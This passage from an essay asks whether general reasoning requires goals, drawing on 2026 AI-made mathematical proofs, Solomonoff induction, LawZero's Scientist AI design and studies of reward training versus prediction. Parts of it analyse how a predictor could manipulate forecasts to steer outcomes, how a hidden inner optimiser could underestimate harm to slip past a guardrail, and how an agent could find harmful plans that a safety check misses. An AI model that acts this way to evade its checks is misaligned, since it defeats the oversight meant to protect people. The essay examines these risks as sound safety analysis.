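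PSI ran copies of a non-public Anthropic model inside its own research system, which had a complete proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day. Scott Aaronson, the computer scientist who posed the problem with Andris Ambainis, is confident in the proof because Lean accepted it and human experts have understood it. Aaronson (2026) writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that he doesn't know how much the research system and the model each contributed.

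The companies have published more about how they ran such models than about how they trained them. The most detailed account is OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about an earlier proof that the standard equations for fluids allow a smoothly moving fluid to reach unlimited speed in finite time. OpenAI used a model that was still in training. Staff divided copies of it into groups, then asked some groups to prove that fluids always stay smooth and others to disprove it. When about 100 copies solved a related problem in roughly 50 hours, staff moved copies from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. Staff also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group, and drew on these in later prompts. The successful group had about 10,000 copies working at once and finished some 88 hours after the effort began.

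Other proofs took much less work. On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 problems. According to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, most of them came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average at about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, the model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it produced results on about 9% of them. An earlier OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture in discrete geometry. OpenAI described that model as a general-purpose reasoner, and nobody had trained it specifically for mathematics or set it up to search through proof strategies.

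### Imitation or search?

Imitation in the narrow sense can't explain these results. A model that wrote only what a typical mathematician would write about local smoothing would have produced another failed attempt. Byrnes allows that language models can go one small step beyond what people know, as most experts do, and some of the proofs may fit that description. The Aaronson-Ambainis proof builds on ideas from several mathematicians, and Aaronson thinks people would very likely have found a proof given some more years. But a proof that settled three central conjectures in every dimension is more than a small step.

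One of the October results was a proof that the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, do not lie in a quarter of the strip where they might have been. In November Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, went further and used the company's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is that all these zeros lie on the strip's centre line. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, recalls being asked at dinner the night before whether this was still several years away.

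A combination of search and imitation explains the proofs better. The models had learned from human mathematics which ideas were worth trying, and they tried a great many, most of which presumably failed. AlphaGo Zero also combined a trained network with search, though it learned from its own games. The models chose steps because those steps might lead to a proof, which is consequentialist reasoning. Their developers may also have rewarded them for correct proofs during training. If so, Byrnes could say that language models had started to draw on consequentialism, which he had always considered possible. His two explanations would still hold, but he would have been wrong to doubt how capable language models could become.

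Nothing known about these runs suggests that the search needed an outcome preference. People chose the problems. In the Navier–Stokes effort, people also noticed that the related solution was promising and reassigned the copies accordingly, so some of the steering that Soares describes came from staff who wanted the problem solved. After the Aaronson-Ambainis proof, PSI's staff set the system to work on related problems, and it improved the result twice along the way. A task aim that people renewed whenever it ran out is enough to account for this. The proofs can't rule out that the models also wanted something, since a valid proof looks the same whatever its author wants.

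The October release shows early signs of the progress that Byrnes thought impossible inside the box. Leech and colleagues report that two other new results in the release were needed for its work on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm could tell which equations have solutions in fractions. Four papers in the release cite the result on the zeta function. Machine-made results have therefore begun to build on one another, but the systems were not sealed off from outside help. The Navier–Stokes agents could read a stored copy of the internet, and staff stepped in during the 88 hours to move them between problems and pass on useful ideas.

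Mathematics is a much weaker test of Soares's argument than of Byrnes's. A proof can be as hard as any drug trial, but the problem doesn't change while the system works on it, a failed attempt uses only computing time, and the finished proof can be checked in Lean. Someone could test Soares's argument by having a system run a business for several years, with unreliable suppliers and rivals who copy it, and then closing the business while it was still profitable. If the system accepted the closure as readily as it had dealt with the suppliers, its persistence would have been a task aim.

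## Can a system that only predicts reason well without wanting anything?

Soares's argument is about systems that carry out projects. A system that only predicts has no project to carry out, and in the 1960s the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff described one that can learn any pattern a computer program could produce. His method, Solomonoff induction, predicts the next symbol in a sequence of 0s and 1s. It considers every possible program, discards those whose output contradicts the sequence so far, and gives each of the others a weight of

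2^(−length of the program in bits)

Each remaining program then contributes to the prediction of the next symbol in proportion to its weight. For example, the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8 might continue with 16 by doubling or with 15 by the cake-cutting rule. If the doubling program is three bits shorter, it has 2³ = 8 times the weight. If these were the only two programs left, 16 would get a probability of 8/9, or 89%.

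Suppose a program 1,000 bits long generates the sequence. The program never contradicts the data, so its weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ always stays in the total, and the probability that the method gives to the whole sequence can't fall below that. This probability at least halves each time the method gives the correct next symbol a probability of one half or less, so that can happen no more than 1,000 times, however long the sequence runs. A similar result covers sequences that are partly random.

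None of this involves a reward. Marcus Hutter added one in 2000 to define AIXI, the ideal agent mentioned earlier as a mind that never questions its goal. AIXI uses essentially the same predictor and scores each action by

Σ 2^(−length of program) × (total reward the program predicts after that action)

The sum covers every program that fits what the agent has seen and done, and the agent assumes it will also choose well later. The agent treats reward as one more thing to predict. The predictor would still work without the scoring and the choice of action. Excellent prediction on any subject with a pattern therefore doesn't logically require a preference about the world. This counts against claim 4, that a general reasoner must have outcome preferences.

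However, no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction. It would have to run infinitely many programs, and no general method can tell whether a program that has stopped producing output will ever produce more. A predictor with unlimited computation could run every program, so it would never have to choose which idea to try first, which is the problem that makes people think reasoning needs goals. Solomonoff induction also can't accurately represent a world that contains it. No program can carry it out, so none of the programs it runs can describe a world in which its forecasts change what happens.

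### LawZero's plan

LawZero, founded by the neural network pioneer Yoshua Bengio, wants to build a predictor that a real computer can run. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe the planned system, Scientist AI, in mathematical detail in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Like Solomonoff's method, Scientist AI would start out favouring short descriptions, in this case of what causes what.

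Fornasiere and colleagues divide agency into three components, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A set of scales can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails. Goal-directedness means preferring some outcomes to others, and intelligence covers learning, memory and inference. LawZero wants systems with high intelligence, few affordances and almost no goal-directedness. This plan assumes that a designer can increase intelligence without increasing goal-directedness, which people who accept claim 4 would deny.

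### Separating claims from facts

The first step is to relabel the training data, which Bengio and colleagues call contextualization. Software would turn a sentence from a website into a record that a particular source made a claim at a particular time. For example, the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. That record is true even though the claim is false. Only direct measurements, program outputs, and proven statements would go in as plain facts.

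Whenever its data include someone's statement that X, the system must consider the truth of X as one possible explanation for the statement. Suppose the system initially gives X a 50% probability. A careful surveyor would report X with 90% probability if it were true and 10% if it were false, so her report raises the probability of X to 90%. Members of a club would say X with 90% probability whether or not it were true, so their statements leave the probability of X at 50%. The system could learn a lot about the club from a thousand more of these statements, but the probability of X would not change.

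This is supposed to let the system learn about people without learning to act like them. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compares it to a psychologist who can study a sociopath without behaving like one. The system would also treat a moral statement such as "torture is wrong" as a record of who said it. Bengio and colleagues don't promise that it would discover any moral truths. According to LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the system could predict whether an action would break a moral principle without caring about the principle. If that worked, it would also count against claim 5, that a general reasoner must have moral or human values.

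Bengio and colleagues list what the relabelling must achieve but don't provide a finished method. Some cases would be difficult, such as a published measurement that later turns out to come from a broken instrument.

### The Predictor and the Explainer

The central part of the system is the Predictor, a neural network that takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. For example, it might return 0.05 for the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. Training starts from random weights, not from an existing language model, and pushes the network towards the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from the prior and the data by the rules of probability. The training penalty reaches zero only when every answer matches these probabilities. Bengio and colleagues call such answers honest, though they could still be wrong if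 the data were poor.

Hard questions need intermediate steps, and a second network, the Explainer, proposes them. Suppose someone asks whether a bridge will open by June, and the Explainer suggests considering whether the steel has arrived. The Predictor gives that a probability of 0.7. It puts the chance of opening on time at 0.8 if the steel has arrived and 0.1 if it hasn't. The answer is then

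0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59

For an unproved mathematical statement, the Explainer might propose a proof sketch, and the Predictor would estimate how likely each step was to be correct.

### Training that ignores consequences

A network trained on the outcomes of its published forecasts might learn to make them come true, like a forecaster who predicts a fire at a shop and would burn it down to improve her score. To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues require "consequence-invariant" training, in which nothing may reward, penalise or select a Predictor because of the effects of releasing its answers. The Predictor learns from a fixed set of data. It can still learn to forecast the effects of its answers, because questions about them are like any other questions.

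One of their examples shows why accuracy alone isn't enough. A number moves up or down by 1 at each step, and the chance that it goes up equals the Predictor's published forecast, as long as that forecast is between 25% and 75%. Publishing any forecast in this range makes it accurate, so a Predictor could steer the number to 10 without losing accuracy by publishing 75% whenever the number was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above.

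Bengio and colleagues rule this out with a symmetry condition. If the prior treats up and down alike, a Predictor that publishes 75% when the number is at 5 must publish 25% when it is at −5, which would push the number away from 10. But they acknowledge that the condition allows a Predictor to steer towards 0, because pushing inwards from both sides is symmetrical. They also impose the condition on the training process, not on the finished Predictor, which could still break it by making lopsided errors.

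### How likely is a dangerous Predictor?

Separate code, called the Scaffold, sits between the Predictor and its users. It includes a Guardrail, which uses the Predictor to compare the risk of harm from releasing an answer with the risk from withholding it. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would and a 30% chance that releasing the 55% figure would lead to harm, so the Scaffold withholds it.

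A Predictor is dangerous, in the sense that Bengio and colleagues use, if releasing its answers through the Guardrail would raise the risk of a specified harm by more than a set amount. They prove that at every stage of training,

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

The definition of R sorts all possible Predictors into groups with similar training error. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group when the weights are random. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. If C were a billion, the bound would be 100%, which is uninformative.

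The proof is short because the overall chance is an average over the groups and no group's share exceeds C × R. Showing that C and R are small is harder, and Bengio and colleagues say nobody can compute either directly in practice.

They argue that R is small because serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. They imagine a Guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to approve 100 harmful replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of the Predictors in a group made any given one of these 10,000 mistakes, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They present this only as an illustration, and independence is very doubtful. A network uses the same weights for every answer, so a single fault, such as treating flattery as harmless, could cause all 10,000 mistakes. If 1% of the Predictors in the group had that fault, R would be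 at least 1%.

They argue that C should be small because nothing in training points towards harm, so training could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident. This is plausible, but the theorem assumes a limit on C. Researchers could show that R is large by finding many dangerous Predictors in one group, but finding none wouldn't show that R is small. Sampling from the groups that matter most would also be hard, because a network with random weights is almost never accurate.

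The bound doesn't cover deliberate misuse or honest mistakes. It also measures danger by the posterior's estimates, so a hazard that can't be inferred from the data wouldn't count. And it doesn't address how well the Predictor would reason. Bengio and colleagues argue separately that its answers would approach the posterior with enough computing power, but they don't say how much that would be.

### Choosing the intermediate steps

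Thousands of statements bear on whether the bridge will open on time, and the Explainer can propose only a few. It therefore has to prioritise some over others, as any thinker with limited time must. Bengio and colleagues describe it as a learned, amortised model, so it would select statements using what it learned in training. A statement is worth proposing if it makes the answer more accurate, which is a task aim. Similarly, they say that any part of the system that learns to choose tools must count a choice as successful for reducing prediction error, not for its effects in the world.

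Fornasiere and colleagues don't require the Explainer, which they call the generator, to be neutral. It could even produce self-serving arguments, because the Predictor would judge them. With a perfect Predictor, the choice of steps couldn't distort the answer. By the rules of probability, the bridge would have a 0.59 chance of opening on time whether the Explainer asked about the steel, the weather or something irrelevant. An imperfect Predictor would give slightly different answers depending on the steps, and a biased Explainer could keep choosing steps that led to errors in the same direction. Training penalises differences between the answers but might not remove them all.

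### Forecasts that change the outcome

Suppose a trusted system publishes the chance that a bank will fail. If it publishes 2%, customers leave their money there, and the chance really is 2%. If it publishes 90%, they rush to withdraw it, and the chance really is 90%. Both forecasts are accurate, so a system that aims only at accuracy has no basis for choosing between them.

Sometimes no forecast is accurate. If drivers avoid a road whenever the published chance of a traffic jam is above 50%, the real chance might be 10% after such a forecast and 80% after any other.

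Bengio and colleagues deal with this by never asking the Predictor to choose. It answers only hypothetical questions, such as how likely the bank would be to fail if the system published 2%. The Scaffold then looks for a forecast q that satisfies

q = the chance of the event if the system publishes q

If several forecasts qualify, it picks one by an explicit rule, such as preferring the one with the lowest risk of harm. If none qualifies, it picks the forecast that comes closest, which is 50% in the traffic example.

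Under a rule about harm, the forecast for the bank would presumably be 2%. That preference between two futures comes from whoever wrote the rule, and the Predictor doesn't need to share it. The system still has to answer the hypothetical questions correctly, which Fornasiere and colleagues call an open problem. A new Predictor has no record of its own effects to learn from. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up small cases in which forecasts affect events and adding the results to the training data.

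### A planner inside the Predictor

To predict a grandmaster's next move, a system has to work out which moves are good, and to predict what a fraudster will say, it may have to work out which lie would succeed. An accurate predictor of people might therefore develop something like planning, just as the chess network learned to look two turns ahead without a search program. The concern is that the system could then use this planning to choose answers for their effects rather than their accuracy. AI safety researchers use the term "inner optimiser" for a search process that develops inside a network during training, and its aim may differ from the training objective.

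Bengio and colleagues reply that an inner optimiser with a harmful plan would either reveal it in the Explainer's written steps or have to keep underestimating harm, which training penalises. But the penalty could be tiny on average. If the right estimate of harm is 30% and the Predictor says 1%, its expected log score on that question is worse by about 0.78. If only one question in a million is like this, these errors add less than a millionth to the average penalty over all questions. The design guarantees questions about harm a share of the training, which would help, but the few relevant to a particular plan could still be rare among them. The defence would then depend on R and C being small. Bengio and colleagues also admit that a network might hold beliefs it can't express as statements.

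An inner optimiser with a lasting aim in the world would have an outcome preference. That would be a serious design failure, but it would support claim 4 only if the preference also made the Predictor better at predicting. To work out which lie would succeed, the Predictor needs only the fraudster's aim, which it can borrow, just as the solicitor borrowed the aim of a client she disliked when she planned the defence.

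### Experiments and tools

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum essay that seems to address an earlier version of the plan, argues that a system can't understand the world without acting on it. For example, people who take vitamins might be healthier because the vitamins work, because healthy people are more inclined to take them, or because rich people are healthier and buy more vitamins. Surveys can't show which explanation is right without further assumptions. A commenter replied that some assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes usually precede their effects and that people are usually right when they talk about causes. The author answered that a system relying on these would be an index of human knowledge, not a scientist.

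The essay is right about surveys, but the record of a randomised trial shows what happened when someone acted, so a Predictor could learn from it whether the vitamins worked without giving anyone a pill. New questions may need new trials, which Bengio and colleagues leave to people or to the Scaffold. The Scaffold could also search databases and run other tools under explicit rules. The Predictor could estimate how much each possible trial would reveal, but as with the drug trial discussed earlier, someone else would have to weigh the risk to patients.

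This division of labour might be slow, and the essay predicts that LawZero will always be behind laboratories that let their AI explore. But Bengio thinks his design might be more capable than current models. Wiblin, who interviewed him in April 2026, doubted this because companies would presumably already be investing in the idea if he were right. Bengio answered that he hadn't yet published the mathematics and that fierce competition kept companies focused on small improvements to their current methods.

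If LawZero did fall behind, the cause might be a lack of money. It had raised about $35 million by then, while a Predictor on the scale of the leading models would cost billions. The gap would support claim 4 only if it remained when both kinds of system had the same computing power, data and experimental results.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

Someone could use the Predictor to choose actions, as Armstrong proposed for his Oracle. Bengio told the podcast 80,000 Hours that he was developing an agent that would use the Predictor to estimate how likely each action was to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal.

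He acknowledged that a clever enough agent might find harmful actions that the Guardrail wrongly classified as safe. If each of 1,000 harmful plans has a 1% chance of passing the check, an agent that tries them all will find about ten that pass. Part of his answer is that the Predictor should estimate how reliable its own estimates are, so that the system can reject questions it can't answer reliably. That would help only where the Predictor was less confident when it was less accurate.

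### What LawZero has built

None of LawZero's 2026 papers on Scientist AI reports a trained Predictor. The one experiment on LawZero's publications page, *Research*, tested whether existing language models could detect disturbances to their own internal activity. Patriquin's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (2026) reports that LawZero had about 40 staff in July and that its immediate goal was to build a guardrail for other companies' models. Be Giant's November magazine article *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

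Nobody has been able to compare a Predictor with the language models that proved the 2026 theorems. Bengio and colleagues argue that relabelled text would contain everything a language model learns from ordinary text, but they haven't tested this. They suggest retraining an existing language model on relabelled data to see whether it becomes safer and reasons more accurately, which should be cheaper than building the full system.

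### Which claims would the system refute?

If the design works, the Predictor and the Explainer together would be a counterexample to claim 4, because they would solve unfamiliar problems in many steps without favouring any state of the world. They would still be consistent with claims 2 and 3, because the Explainer selects ideas, the Predictor rates them, and both serve the aim of accuracy. The Predictor could answer some questions in one pass without the Explainer, but Bengio and colleagues expect such answers to be less reliable on unfamiliar problems.

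The whole system also includes the Guardrail, which withholds any answer that would add too much risk of the specified harm. It does this for every question, so the system has a lasting tendency to favour futures without that harm and chooses its outputs accordingly. That is an outcome preference, though a narrow one, written by people, that the system can act on only by withholding answers. The whole system is therefore not a counterexample to claim 4. But its reasoning doesn't depend on this preference. Without the Guardrail, the Predictor would still give the toxin recipe a 55% chance of working.

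## Do language models learn to reason from prediction or from reward?

LawZero is betting that a system can learn to reason well by learning to predict. Today's language models provide a partial test, because developers train them first on prediction and then on reward. Researchers can therefore compare the same model before and after reward training. If only reward training produced good reasoning, LawZero's approach would look less promising. Some people would also take that result as evidence that reasoning needs goals, although a model doesn't necessarily want the rewards used to train it.

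### Counting attempts

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model. On 120 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, the model got 10.0% right on an average attempt. After reward training, in which a program checked its answers to other problems, it got 19.3% right.

A model that fails on one attempt may succeed on another, so researchers also measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem in a fraction p of its attempts, then

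pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem in 2% of its attempts has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. A test that allows only one attempt would usually make the model look incapable of solving it.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues used pass@k to compare base models with reward-trained ones. The reward-trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models caught up with many. The base models could also already produce the reward-trained models' solutions. Distillation, or training a model on text written by a stronger one, did add new ways of reasoning.

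The model that Zhang and Lu's team tested follows the same pattern. These figures come from a separate run with more attempts per problem.

| Attempts (k) | Base model | After reward training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% |

Pass@k can overstate the reasoning ability of a model that guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would have about a 23% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 256 attempts. Some of the correct answers that the base model reached only after many attempts may therefore be lucky guesses. The researchers also had an answer key, whereas someone using the model would need another way to tell which of the 256 answers is right.

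### Why reward training can narrow a model's range

In GRPO, a common method of reward training, the model attempts each problem several times. Each attempt then gets a number called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and gets two right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right attempts have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the network to make the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

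*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that if every attempt at a problem fails, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that problem. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, eight attempts will all fail 85% of the time. Reward training therefore mostly strengthens solutions the model already finds fairly often.

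Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, found that learning to solve some problems through reinforcement learning made small models less likely to solve others. Accuracy on a single attempt kept rising, but after about 300 training steps pass@256 fell below the base model's. Both can happen if, for example, training raises the success rate on one problem from 20% to 60% and lowers it on another from 2% to zero. The average success rate on one attempt then rises from 11% to 30%, while average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%. Pass@k improved when Nguyen and colleagues concentrated training on problems that the model rarely solved and added a safeguard against forgetting.

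### Better answers without reward training

If reward training mostly makes a model's existing solutions more likely, the same benefit might be possible without it. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) proposed a method called power sampling, which favours whole answers that are likely under the base model. If the base model gives an answer probability p, power sampling is designed to produce it with a probability proportional to p⁴. An answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

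An older, simpler way to make a model less random is to lower its "temperature", which sharpens the choice of each token, or piece of text, separately. Suppose a model can open a solution in two ways. Opening A has a 40% probability and always leads to the same solution. Opening B has a 60% probability and leads to either of two solutions, each with an overall probability of 30%. Sharpening the choice of opening by a power of four makes the model choose B 84% of the time. Power sampling sharpens the probabilities of whole solutions instead, so the model chooses A 61% of the time, because A leads to the single most likely solution. The choice of opening then depends on where each one leads, which is a little like planning.

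Calculating these probabilities exactly would require adding up a term for every possible answer. Karan and Du's program instead writes part of an answer, picks a random point in it and rewrites everything after that point. It keeps the new version with a probability that depends on how likely each version is under the model, and repeats this many times as the answer grows. The program generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

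Karan and Du tested the method on a 7-billion-weight model that specialises in mathematics. The reward training in the last row used only mathematics problems.

| Method | Mathematics | Programming | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reward training | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling achieved 87% of the gain from reward training in mathematics, and did better than reward training in programming. But lowering the temperature alone achieved 67% of the gain in mathematics, so much of the improvement came from making the model's outputs less random.

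Power sampling has done worse on harder problems. On the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, Zhang and Lu's team found that it got 11.7% right, compared with 23.0% for the reward-trained model. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, got 15.0%. That was a single run with nine correct answers, so its lead over power sampling may be due to chance, but there is no sign that power sampling is better. Power sampling also nearly doubled the share of answers that ended in repetition, from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so a method that favours likely text may favour it too. On easier problems, power sampling brought a small gain, about 18% as large as the gain from reward training.

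Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, argue that programs of this kind don't produce answers with the intended probabilities in any realistic amount of time. They tried a much simpler procedure. A model writes 16 answers in parallel, and after every 64 tokens the procedure keeps the four most likely and copies them. On one base model, this got 70.0% of mathematics problems right, compared with 70.6% for a faster relative of power sampling and 63.1% for low temperature alone. Selecting likely text seems to explain most of the benefit.

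Talwar and colleagues also trained models to match the intended probabilities more closely, and the same base model then collapsed into very short answers. Likelihood is a useful sign of a good answer, but optimizing for it too closely rewards saying almost nothing, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each token has a probability of 90%, a text of 10 tokens has a probability of 35%, and a text of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.003%.

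### Borrowing one token in 25

Zhang and colleagues then looked for the token choices that made the reward-trained model better. They ran it alongside the base model and compared the two models' most likely tokens at each step. If these matched, the base model generated the next token, and if they differed, the researchers used the trained model's choice. Only about 4% of the tokens came from the trained model, but accuracy rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, which is 90.5% of the gain from reward training.

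The trained model nearly always began with "Alright". Making the base model begin with the same word was enough alone to produce 35% of the gain. The rest was harder to imitate. In one solution, the base model added two numbers and was about to move on when the trained model chose "Wait" as the next word, and a check for double-counting followed. When the researchers tried to copy this habit with a rule that inserted "Wait" at certain points, accuracy fell to 4.5%. The trained model had learned when a check was worthwhile, which the rule didn't capture. In a sample of successful answers, most of the tokens borrowed from the trained model were ordinary changes of wording, so it isn't clear how many of them mattered.

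Changing 4% of the tokens can change the reasoning substantially, because each token borrowed from the trained model affects everything the base model writes afterwards. Answers written by the two models together were nearly twice as long as the base model's own. With 256 attempts at each problem, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems, while the trained model alone solved 61.4%. The trained model's choices therefore helped solve some problems that it did not solve alone.

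Some of the gain from reward training comes from presentation alone. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, examined the internal activity of a 1.5-billion-weight model during this training. The reward required both a correct answer and a particular format. The largest changes were in features for formatting, such as paragraph breaks and the markers around mathematical expressions. Strengthening these features in the original model, without reward training, reproduced about 80% of the gain.

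Accuracy rose from 5.0% to 17.5% during training by the reward's strict standard, which also required the right format. When Du and colleagues ignored the format, it rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%. In one case, the untrained model got the correct answer, 7, but didn't put it between the required markers. However, over another 2,000 training steps, accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. Du and colleagues also found features that the model needed for arithmetic. The untrained model had them too, but their activity faded as it wrote, whereas the trained model sustained it. Artificially adding that activity to the untrained model recovered only a small part of the gain, so the trained model was also using these features in some new way over the course of an answer.

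### When reward adds an ability

Researchers can't easily tell whether reward training taught a model something new unless they know exactly what was in its pre-training data. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this difficulty by training very small models, with 100 million weights, entirely on artificial problems. A typical problem describes the numbers of animals in several places and how those numbers depend on each other. Its difficulty is the number of arithmetic operations needed to solve it. To exclude lucky guesses, the researchers counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

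The models learned from problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reward training made them more reliable on these problems but didn't raise pass@128. When the reward training used problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could occasionally solve, pass@128 rose both on these and on problems with 15 to 20, which they had almost never solved. Zhang, Neubig and Yue conclude that reward adds an ability only when pre-training has left room for improvement and the practice problems are at the edge of what the model can do.

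The model must also have learned some basics in pre-training. Reward training could teach the models to solve hard problems in a new setting, such as a school instead of a zoo, if at least 1% of their pre-training data consisted of very simple problems in that setting. With 0.1% or none, it failed. These results may be compatible with those of Yue and colleagues, since base models have usually seen a lot of ordinary mathematics and programming, which may leave little for reward training to add.

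Cai and colleagues trained five existing models with 7 or 8 billion weights at the edge of their ability. For each model, they found problems it solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, gave it 20 solutions written with guidance from a teacher, and then used reward training on problems of suitable difficulty. After three rounds, pass@256 averaged 9.8 percentage points higher than in the base models, whereas ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5 points. Across the five models, 226 of 538 previously unsolved problems became solvable, though 38 problems that had been solvable no longer were.

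But the models had learned to predict the teacher's solutions, so the improvement doesn't come from reward alone. Yue and colleagues had already found that learning from a stronger model could add new ways of reasoning. The teacher may have supplied the new ideas, and reward training may have made the models use them reliably.

### What about the leading models?

Most of the models in these experiments have between 100 million and 8 billion weights and are small compared with the leading systems. The companies whose models proved the theorems of 2026 haven't released those models or their base models, so outsiders can't repeat the experiments on them and don't know how much reward training contributed to the proofs.

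AlphaGo Zero is evidence that reward can produce great ability when there is always some success to reinforce. It had no human games to imitate, but it played against itself, so every game had a winner. In mathematics, a model can fail every attempt at a problem, but a developer can keep supplying problems that the model solves some of the time, and a company can afford to do far more of this than a university can.

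The distinction between finding an ability and creating one also becomes less useful on very hard problems. A base model gives at least a tiny probability to every possible text, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write any proof. Suppose a base model would find a certain proof once in a billion attempts, and reward training raised this to once in ten. If 10,000 copies of the base model each made one attempt a day, they would take about 270 years on average to find the proof. In practice, reward training would have made the difference between having the proof and not having it, even though the base model could already have produced it.

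### Rating thoughts without a reward

All this evidence fits claim 1, that some training objective or selection process must have shaped the reasoner, but that objective doesn't have to be reward. Predicting text enabled Qwen3-4B-Base to solve many competition problems given enough attempts. Reward training made it much more reliable, and under the right conditions can extend what a model can do. A value-free reasoner trained only to predict might therefore need more computing power, or an outside program to check its answers, to match a reward-trained one.

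Power sampling might look like a counterexample to claim 2, that a reasoner must evaluate its thoughts, because it improves reasoning without a reward or an answer key. But choosing text by its likelihood is also a form of evaluation. Talwar and colleagues show how close it is to reward training. Suppose training gives each answer a reward r and penalises the model for moving away from the base model, with β setting the size of the penalty. The best the model can then do is give each answer a probability proportional to

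p × e^(r/β)

If the reward is r = 3β × ln p, this becomes p × p³ = p⁴, which is the target of power sampling. Power sampling is therefore equivalent to rewarding a model for writing text to which it already assigns high probability.

A base model that writes a single answer assigns a probability to every possible next token, even though it doesn't compare whole answers. Usually these probabilities affect only the wording. But when the options are "So" and "Wait", they affect whether the model draws a conclusion or checks for a mistake, so they serve to evaluate thoughts. This is amortised optimisation, since the model has learned in advance how to rate the options and uses nothing like a separate critic. It first learns these ratings from prediction, and reward training can then improve them.

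Likelihood measures how well an answer fits the text that the model learned from, not whether the answer is correct. A likely answer tends to be correct when people have written plenty of good solutions to similar problems, but not when the likeliest text is a common mistake or a very short answer. This may be why power sampling did well on standard problems and poorly on the hardest ones.

### Being rewarded and wanting reward

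The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training a model with reward does not necessarily make it want reward, so the training alone does not show that the model has an outcome preference. He imagined a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations active in the robot's network at the time, such as those for recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The robot may come to care about tidying up, or may only acquire a set of habits. Even if it later learns what the button does, it has no reason to seize the button unless it already cares about the button being pressed.

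The advantage formula illustrates his point. The reward goes into a calculation that adjusts the network, and the network doesn't need to receive it as an input. If all eight attempts at a problem get the full reward, every advantage is zero and nothing changes, just as when all eight fail. So the reward helps determine which of the model's tendencies become stronger, rather than being something the model gets to enjoy.

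Later experiments fit this account. Talwar and colleagues cite work in which models got better at mathematics even when the rewards were mostly unrelated to whether their answers were right, or tended to favour wrong ones. This suggests that training strengthened habits the models already had. If the models had simply learned to pursue whatever earned reward, these rewards should have made them worse. Other researchers used a model's own confidence as the only reward and matched the results of ordinary reward training on the kind of problem the model was trained on.

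Du and colleagues also found that a few worked examples in the prompt could improve accuracy by much of the amount that reward training does. On simple word problems, the examples raised a base model's accuracy from 39.6% to 74.8%, compared with 76.0% for the reward-trained model without examples. On harder problems, they produced less than half of the gain from reward training. If a few examples can make a model without reward training behave almost like a reward-trained one, that behaviour is poor evidence of a desire for reward.

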